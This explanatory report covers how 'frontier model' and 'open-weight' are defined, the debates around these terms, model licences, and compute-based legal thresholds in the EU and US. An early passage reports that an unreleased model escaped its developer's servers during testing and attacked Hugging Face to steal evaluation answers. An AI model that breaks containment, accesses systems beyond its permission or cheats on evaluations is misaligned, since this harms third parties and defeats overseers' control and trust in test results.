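The first case would arise if thorough testing showed that the year's best model gave no real help with weapons or cyberattacks. It would still be a frontier model by rank, but under the definition of Anderljung and colleagues it would count only until the answer was clear. In practice the answer may never be clear, because a failed test can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the right way to draw it out. Few developers of a leading model are therefore likely to prove that it falls outside the category. GPT-4 is fairly close to a real example, since it was the leading model when Anderljung and colleagues judged that existing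 models did not appear dangerous enough to qualify.

A model can be dangerous before it is released. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during internal tests, broke out of the company's servers and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A definition that depended on release would have excluded that model. None of the four definitions requires the model being examined to have been released, and the Seoul commitments explicitly cover development as well as deployment.

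Hidden models also complicate rankings. If "the most advanced models" include those that companies keep to themselves, a model that leads every public ranking might not match them, and outsiders couldn't check. The Forum's rule handles this better than the others because an unreleased model can qualify, but only widely deployed models can disqualify others. However, the resulting list may be a poor guide to what the leading companies can do. Public lists have the same weakness. Sexton's list of seven frontier models, for example, includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could use, rather than the company's more capable model with restricted access.

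The definitions differ most on open-weight models, which have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months. A strict reading of the Seoul wording excludes a model that is eight months behind, while the Forum's rule includes it for a short time. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have qualified under the Forum's rule at its debut in October 2026, because the leading models ahead of it also dated from that year. Sexton's list is also broad, with DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 alongside the American models. It has one model from each of seven companies, which suggests that in everyday use "frontier model" often means the best model that a leading company sells.

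The danger-based definition is the most useful here. Suppose a closed model could help an amateur make a weapon, and an open-weight model reaches the same level eight months later. The second model is at least as dangerous, and may be more so because nobody can withdraw it. A model stays in this category even after others overtake it, so the number of frontier models in this sense tends to grow, while a ranking always has roughly the same number of places at the top. A model would leave the category only if the danger went away, for instance because software companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

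A regulator worried about weapons should therefore not rely on a model's rank for long. Rank is the better guide for someone who wants to know how far AI has advanced, and most writers now use "frontier" in that sense. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance should not consider only those models.

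### Objections to the word

Some critics would rather drop the term than define it better, partly because of its history. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) points out that Americans used the idea of a frontier to justify land grabs and imperialism, and warns that it could similarly excuse exploitation by AI companies. Gina Helfrich's journal article *The harms of terminology* (2024) makes a related case for rejecting the term altogether. *The Next Frontier Model*, an essay on AI-generated images, cites Helfrich's view that "frontier AI" continues a colonial mindset. It adds its own comparison with nineteenth-century paintings of the American West, which drew settlers with pictures of beautiful empty land and left out the people driven from it.

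It is hard to say how much a metaphor like this affects anyone's behaviour. "Frontier" has long been used fairly innocently in phrases such as "research frontier", and many people who use it are probably not thinking of settlers. But words do seem to influence policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI, cites a study which found that policymakers tend to favour definitions of AI that emphasise human-like performance, while researchers tend to favour technical ones. The study suggested that this might lead policymakers to concentrate on future threats. This evidence is about the definition of "AI", not the word "frontier", but it makes the critics' concern more plausible.

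The charge of hype has had more influence on the public debate. Ravindran and colleagues summarise Helfrich as arguing that "frontier AI" is hypothetical rather than real, and that its focus on "existential risk", the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Others made similar criticisms before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Making Science Public quotes Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation, who wrote that the government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks on it were "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, saw no evidence of an existential threat, and pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. After the summit, an opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023) accused the politicians involved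 of "safety washing".

Defenders of the term have answered the charge that it is a distraction. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current AI, and that rules for frontier models would complement that work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends thinking ahead about the effects of frontier AI, provided that people stay humble about what they know and consider only futures they can reasonably understand from present evidence. These are fair replies to the claim that interest in frontier models *must* crowd out everything else, but they are weaker against Stilgoe's complaint about what one government had actually put on its agenda.

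Later events have weakened the claim that the dangers are imaginary, at least for cyberattacks. By mid-2026, companies were restricting access to models because of their hacking ability, and one unreleased model had attacked a real company. Some of the capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues could only describe as possible in 2023 now exist. This does not show that AI threatens human survival, the claim that Sharkey rejected, or make a biased policing system any less harmful.

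Stilgoe also said that OpenAI had coined the term, but it was already in use in 2018, and only four of the 24 people listed on the July 2023 paper gave OpenAI as an affiliation. Although the industry did not invent the term, it helped to define it. Several others listed on the paper worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere, and OpenAI published the paper on its own website.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, criticise governments for speaking of a historic transformation yet producing mostly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes of conduct and safety institutes with few powers. If the language was meant to frighten politicians into strict regulation, it had not worked well. It may even have helped AI companies, because governments presented their products as enormously important while requiring little of the companies themselves.

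Another objection is that "the frontier" implies there is only one. In the talk *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, Jernite (2026), Hugging Face's head of machine learning and society, argued that this makes people think bigger is better and that progress belongs to a few rich companies. Jernite listed other frontiers, including training cost, speed, openness and small size. The examples included VibeThinker, a model from the Chinese company Weibo with only 1.5 billion parameters, which Jernite put at the level of Claude 4 in mathematics and programming. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this argument, but the examples are real achievements that a single ranking would hide.

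Ravindran and colleagues define the frontier more exactly. They recommend plotting models by performance and by the computing they need, and treating the edge of the plot as the frontier. A model is on the edge if no other model performs better with the same computing or equally well with less. A small model that needs little computing can therefore be on the frontier, as can a huge one.

This use of the metaphor is better for anyone choosing a model on a budget, but less helpful for someone who wants to know what the most capable AI can do. VibeThinker matches Claude 4 in two subjects, but that does not make it as good a general-purpose model, and Jernite accepts that larger and more expensive models have kept raising scores on harder benchmarks. The term "most capable general-purpose models" would avoid most of the objections to "frontier models", although someone would still have to decide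 how to measure capability.

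## What makes a model open-weight, and is that the same as open source?

A model is open-weight if the public can download its trained weights. It is open source only if the developer also releases what people need to study and rebuild it, on terms that let anyone use it for any purpose. All open-source models are therefore open-weight, but very few open-weight models are open source. The meaning of "open source" is more disputed, mainly because people disagree about whether the developer has to release the training data.

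### What a release can contain

A developer can publish much more than the weights. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components, including several kinds of code, data and documentation. These are the most important ones, together with the licence that covers them:

| Part of the release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture (the design of the network) | See how the layers fit together, and load the weights correctly |
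| Final weights | Run the model and fine-tune it |
| Inference code (the software that runs the finished model) | Get the model working quickly and repeat the developer's tests |
| Training code | See how the developer trained the model, and repeat or change the process |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, and add or remove material before retraining |
| Description of the training data | Look for likely gaps and prejudices, and assemble a similar dataset |
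| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Study how the model's abilities developed |
| Licence | Find out what they may legally do with everything else |

A developer can release a model's components in almost any combination. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer from an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that the architecture, weights and inference code are enough to use a model. Outsiders can write the inference code themselves or have a chatbot write it. Some developers have published their code without the weights, but this helps only the few organisations that can afford to train the model again.

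The weights are much more useful for using a model than for explaining it. When ordinary software goes wrong, a programmer can look for the faulty line of source code, but nobody can read through 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Researchers can still learn a lot from experiments on the weights. But the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says that without the training code or checkpoints, they will struggle to find out when and where a prejudice entered the model.

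### The Open Source AI Definition

The term "open source" dates from 1998. Under the software definition, people must have free access to the source code and be allowed to change it, and the licence cannot limit who uses the program or for what. The source code must also be in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for AI. The Open Source Initiative consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, and its board approved version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

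The definition requires four freedoms, which the Open Source Initiative took from the older free software movement. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To allow this, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and say where people can get or buy the rest.

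The definition therefore allows a developer to keep some of the data private. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that some laws let a developer train on data but not share it. Medical records are the clearest example. With a good enough description of the data, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records and train a similar model. The answers are stricter than the definition on one point. They require developers to share any data that others are free to copy and reshare, while the definition requires only a list of that data and directions for getting it.

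Many open-source supporters were unhappy with this. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Schneier argued that training data is a neural network's source code because the data is how the model gets programmed, so an open-source model with secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replied that people who modify a trained model don't usually start from its data, and that its volunteers had judged the training and data-processing code more important for that purpose. It also thought that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

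Whether the weights are enough to modify a model depends on the change someone wants to make. To turn a general chatbot into one that drafts legal letters, even the original developer would start from the weights. To remove one newspaper's articles from what the model has learned, the most reliable method is to retrain without them, which requires the training data. Critics sometimes compare releasing only the weights to releasing only a compiled program, the file that a computer runs, which nobody would call open source. This is a good argument about transparency but a weaker one about modification, because weights are much easier to change than a compiled program.

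Others found the definition too strict. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source group, summarise their argument that developers had made thousands of new versions of Meta's Llama models without the training code, and that none of the leading commercial releases met the definition. The slides also quote Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who did not yet know whether respecting users' rights required public training data and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. A year after the definition's release, FOSS Force (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still not persuaded. Some critics thought the term "open source" should not apply to AI at all.

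When volunteers tried the definition on real models, five passed: Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder, Google's T5 and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing parts or their legal terms. A few others, such as BLOOM, would probably have passed with a different licence. The Initiative says these results were part of developing the definition and do not certify the models.

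### Other standards and the G7's labels

White and colleagues distinguish completeness from openness, which people often confuse. A release is complete if it includes all the components, and open if the licences let people use those components freely. The lowest of their framework's three classes, Class III, requires the architecture, final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and Class I adds the training data, the data-processing code and the intermediate checkpoints. A release doesn't qualify for a class if any component required for that class has a restrictive licence.

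The Open Source AI Definition falls between Class II and Class I. It requires the data-processing code, which Class II does not, but it does not always require the data. A model can therefore reach Class III, which the framework calls "Open Model", without being open source.

Some definitions depend only on whether the weights are available. The OECD uses "open-weight" for any foundation model with publicly available trained weights, and discusses licences separately. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the phrase "widely available model weights", without the word "open", in the title of a 2024 report. These definitions are useful for studying misuse, since a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who has downloaded a model.

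According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the text, digital ministers from the G7 group of seven large, rich democracies approved four labels on 29 May 2026. The G7 calls the labels a non-binding reference.

| Label | What the developer releases | Licence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country | Llama 2 |
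| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them | Open source | gpt-oss-20b |
| Open Source AI | The above, training code, and training data where possible | Open source | None in the survey described below |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | The above and all the training data | Open source | OLMo |

For "Open Source AI", the G7 accepts a description of the data in place of the data only if sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. That is narrower than the Open Source Initiative's rule. The G7 also treats openness as a spectrum, while Stefano Maffulli, as the Initiative's director, had insisted in 2025 that open source was a yes-or-no threshold. The two positions are compatible, because a spectrum can include a threshold.

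The G7's label "Open Weights AI" is more likely to cause confusion. It applies only to models with an open-source licence, but most people call any model they can download open-weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight in the usual sense, but Moonshot AI released it under its own licence, so the G7 would probably class it as "Weights Available".

Almost no models qualify for the higher labels. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, applied the labels to 68 models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* and classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available, 20 as Open Weights and none as open source. DeepSeek came fairly close, having released code for reinforcement learning and distillation but not for the whole training process. RedMonk left OLMo and Pythia out of the sample because they could not compete with the models in it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that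 none of 16 notable open releases included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

RedMonk concluded that the G7 had effectively made "open weights" the standard term. It thought this might be the best outcome, because "open source" could then keep its strict meaning for software. That seems sensible as long as people also check the licence.

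### Permissive and restrictive licences

The MIT licence, one of the most permissive, lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction". Users mainly have to keep the copyright notice and accept that there is no warranty. Apache 2.0 is similar but also explicitly grants users a licence to the contributors' patents. Either licence lets a company change a model, build a product on it, and charge for the result without telling the developer.

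Restrictive licences often begin with similar permissions and then add conditions. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), Willison quotes the paragraph Moonshot added to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025. It covers commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and requires their owners to "prominently display 'Kimi K2'" on the user interface. The condition would not affect a student or a small company. A large company might refuse to advertise a competitor, and would then have to pay for a separate agreement or choose another model.

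Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission to use the model, which it could refuse. The licence also prohibited using the model's output to improve other large language models. White and colleagues count such licences as restrictive even when the developer describes the model as open. They also do not consider BLOOM open, because its licence forbids certain harmful uses. Such a ban may be well-intentioned, but it conflicts with the freedom to use a model for any purpose.

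It is not entirely clear how well these licences work on weights. MIT and Apache 2.0 were designed for software, but White and colleagues argue that weights are data and need a data licence. Lawyers have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, and the Open Source AI Definition deliberately takes no position. White and colleagues also cite a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence at all.

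### The charge of "openwashing"

"Openwashing" means presenting something as more open than it is. The usual complaint is that companies call a model open source when they have released only its weights, often with restrictions. For example, Moonshot described Kimi K3 as the first open-source model in its size class, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The company released the weights, a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training technology, which is more than many developers offer, but it used a modified licence.

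In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Marcus argued that open-weight releases benefit from the good reputation of open source but offer few of its advantages. A buyer might also wrongly assume that an "open-source" model is free for any commercial use, and some laws have exemptions for open-source AI, so a company may gain legally from the label. White and colleagues think some of the misuse is innocent, since many developers do not realise that licences written for software are a poor fit for models.

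The usual defence of calling open-weight models open source is that the weights are valuable on their own. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' records without sending them to another company needs the weights, and probably has no use for trillions of words of training text. Retraining a leading model would also be too expensive for most people, even if they had the data. These are strong reasons to welcome open-weight releases, but they do not justify calling them open source instead of open-weight.

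Marcus's claim that weights offer "few of the advantages" seems too strong for customisation, since people with only the weights have adapted models to new languages and professions. It seems about right for transparency, because the weights alone don't let people check whether the training data included a benchmark's questions or whose writing it contained.

### What people can do with a copy

People who have a copy of a model can use it privately, fine-tune it, keep the same version for as long as they like, and study its behaviour in ways that a company's service would not allow.

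People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed service can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, but none of this works on a copy that the developer does not control. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from post-training, and further training can undo it. The OECD lists automated cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent among the main risks, and treats biological and chemical misuse as more speculative. Its summary of the primer *AI openness* adds that people can use one model's weights to find tricks that work on other models.

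Developers can't fix these problems after release, so some remove dangerous knowledge beforehand. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the weights. This is likely to be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills, but someone with suitable data and enough computing power could still try. Removing the data may also make the model less useful to people who defend computer systems. Mistral took the opposite approach a few days later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training had raised that model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

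The Next Web reports that Anthropic switched off its Fable and Mythos models worldwide in June 2026 because the US government had restricted access to them by nationality, which Anthropic could not practically enforce on a shared cloud service. Once a model's weights are published, they cannot be withdrawn like this, which helps customers who depend on the model but is a problem for a government that believes it is dangerous.

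### How much memory does a large model need?

To run a model, a computer has to hold all the weights in fast memory, and the amount it needs is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers often train with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. They or their users can then round the numbers to take up fewer bits, which is called quantisation and usually costs some accuracy. For the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, this gives:

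- at 16 bits, 2.8 × 10¹² × 2 = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 5.6 terabytes
- at 4 bits, 2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The table compares this with two smaller models. The last column shows how many Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, are needed to hold the 4-bit weights.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H200 chips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
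| gpt-oss-20b | About 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 10 |

These figures are minimums, because the computer also needs memory for the text the model is working on. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only about 2% of the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The real files are consistent with this estimate. Willison reports that Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters, is a 1.56-terabyte download, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Outsiders have since compressed it further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of the model at 2.5 bits per parameter. At that rate the whole model would take up about 0.9 terabytes, but QuantTrio still specifies a server with eight H200 chips.

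Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for any one piece of text. It has many sections called experts, and only a few of them process each piece. This saves a lot of arithmetic but little memory, because the next piece may need different experts.

People who rely on another company to run a model of this size have to trust that company with their data. To keep everything on their own machines, most people would need a much smaller model.

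### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, there were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argued against restrictions on open models. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. By early August there were 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed late, and Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had declined to sign.

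The letter defines open-weight models as "AI models that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". The signatories did not ask developers to publish their training code or data. They emphasised the benefits of open weights for customers, such as lower costs, control over their own data and freedom from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders against cyberattacks needed models as good as the attackers', and that outside researchers would find and fix more flaws in models they could examine.

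Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He wanted limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed". He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

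Both sides used "open" to mean that the public can download the weights, so they were not arguing about the definition. Fortune (2026) called the same document a "pro open-source letter", although neither side was asking for open source in the strict sense. The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which they said had shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. This comparison is only partly convincing, because software is easier to check when people can read the source code, and the weights give them nothing similar.

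They may disagree about attackers and defenders partly because they are thinking about different dangers. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and often repair it soon afterwards, so wide access could well help. Amodei's argument is stronger for biology, where a model cannot shorten every step of testing and distributing a vaccine.

Critics doubted that Anthropic's position was as friendly to open models as it sounded. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to outlaw whatever makes such models worth using. Under the testing proposal, an open-weight model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes if testers assume that users will remove its safeguards. A rule that formally treats both alike could then keep the most capable open models off the market. Amodei answered that testing should settle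 whether open models are riskier, and that new training methods might make them safer.

The Next Web pointed to a tension with Anthropic's complaint in June about restrictions on its closed models. Anthropic had objected partly because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability in question. The letter's supporters could make the same argument against restricting open weights. The OECD recommends assessing each release by how much risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and other tools. By that test, an open-weight model that only matches widely available services adds fairly little risk, though it lets people avoid those services' monitoring. The OECD also warns against relying on this comparison alone, because each release makes the next one look less risky.

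## How do laws decide which models count?

Lawmakers need more precise definitions than researchers do, because companies that train AI models have to know whether a law applies to them. Most lawmakers have used thresholds for training compute, which developers can calculate. The European Union sets thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶. The US federal government has instead chosen a test of how well a model can attack computer systems, and has classified the details.

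The table includes two tests that no longer apply and one that is still a draft.

| Law or order | Status | Name of the category | Which models are in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic tier | In force | General-purpose AI model | Models that can do a wide range of tasks; as a guide, those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act, stricter tier | In force | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Models that match the most advanced ones; the Act presumes this above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer can contest it |
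| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Dual-use foundation model | Broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security; reporting line at 10²⁶ operations |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Frontier model | Foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | Replaced March 2026 | Frontier model | A similar compute line plus a minimum compute cost of $100 million; also distilled models |
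| New York RAISE Act, amended version | Enacted | Frontier model | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Frontier model | As in California |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Draft | Frontier model | As in California |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force, but voluntary for developers | Covered frontier model | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |

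### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act has a basic set of rules for "general-purpose AI models", its closest category to foundation models. These models display "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. This definition is as vague about breadth as Stanford's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rule of thumb that developers could check. A model normally counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

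The 10²³ FLOP figure comes from a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of very roughly that size, and seven came to 10²³ FLOP or more. The estimates show why the Commission preferred compute to a parameter count. One of the eight has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another is six times larger but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

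If the rule of thumb misclassifies a model, the Act's general definition prevails. For example, if a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that can only transcribe speech, the model passes the numerical test but is too narrow to be general-purpose. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow its own interpretation when it enforces these rules.

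The stricter tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A model falls into this tier if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition is relative to other models and uses almost the same words as the Seoul commitments. The European Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. Because a developer cannot easily tell in advance how its next model will rank, the Act also presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies.

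To rebut that presumption, a developer must provide evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It must follow the stricter rules while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the stricter tier if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

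Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover a model that a company uses only internally. The European Commission counts such a model as being on the market if the company uses it for work that is essential to a service it provides to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

### Open and modified models in EU law

The EU AI Act exempts some open models from part of the basic rules. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model. The developer does not have to release the training data or code, so an open-weight model can count as "free and open-source" under the Act without meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

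Many open-weight models will instead be disqualified by their licences. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences with restrictions that start once a company has a certain number of users. Meta's 700-million-user clause for Llama 2 is such a restriction. Moonshot AI's clause for Kimi K2 is harder to judge, because the Commission allows developers to require credit but not to restrict use by scale. Developers also cannot make money from access to the model, for example by letting academics use it for free and charging companies. They may ban particular dangerous uses if the ban is proportionate to the risk.

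The exemption is fairly modest. The developer doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and a foreign developer doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, since the weights reveal little about either. A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, even if it is open.

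Companies that fine-tune someone else's model usually do not take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if they change the model significantly. Its rough threshold for a significant change is compute equal to a third of what was used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in "exceptional circumstances". Even then, the company's basic duties cover only its own changes; for example, it must document the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one also goes into the stricter tier.

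The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. With a fixed limit, people who adapt large models would reach it sooner than people who make the same change to small ones. Anyone adapting a model who can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used can instead use a limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

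When developers update their own models, however, the guidelines treat everything they do after the main pretraining run as work on the same model. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore be one model in EU law, even though the second is much better at long tasks. This spares developers from redoing the paperwork with each release, but they have to keep assessing the risks as the model improves.

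### The American line at 10²⁶

The American threshold comes from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order introduced the category "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Until officials wrote a more detailed technical definition, developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No model on the market had used that much computation at the time, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank.

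President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first publicly known model above the threshold, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out the following month.

California then used the same number in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by moving part of the work into post-training. The definition does not mention how dangerous a model is or how it ranks against others, so a model above the threshold counts as a frontier model even if it performs poorly or newer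 models overtake it.

The strictest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. A university or start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have lighter obligations.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, which may use little training compute themselves. It also set a floor of $100 million in compute costs, which would have excluded less expensive training runs. Amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language, including the revenue test. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it removes a useful way to address distillation.

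Illinois used the same definition in SB 315. By October 2026 all three states had enacted their laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would add a matching federal definition. The proposal covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models, but was still a discussion draft in August.

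### A category with a classified test

Trump's own order, Executive Order 14409, uses no compute threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and dated 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models pass that capability threshold.

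This definition is based on danger, like the research definition of July 2023, but it covers only hacking. A model excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify. The designation also has few direct consequences, because developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

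The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order did not itself define a "covered frontier model". It warned that the government could miss important models if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow.

Officials showed the resulting framework to some companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once released. It also seemed likely to exclude many companies with less advanced systems. A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to add open-weight models.

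Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so early review is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The officials might reply that reviewers will already have seen a closed model with similar abilities, but this holds only while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, as they usually do. Lobbying may also have been a factor, since Nvidia and many other companies had signed their letter against restrictions on open models less than two weeks earlier.

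Keeping the test secret is reasonable, since developers could train their models to do well or badly on questions they had seen. Hiding the rest of the framework is harder to defend. Mitchell quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public-records request for the framework's text. Without that text, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular closed model is covered.

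### Working out a model's training compute

The compute thresholds are much easier to apply. For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model learned from. For each token, the network multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

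Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

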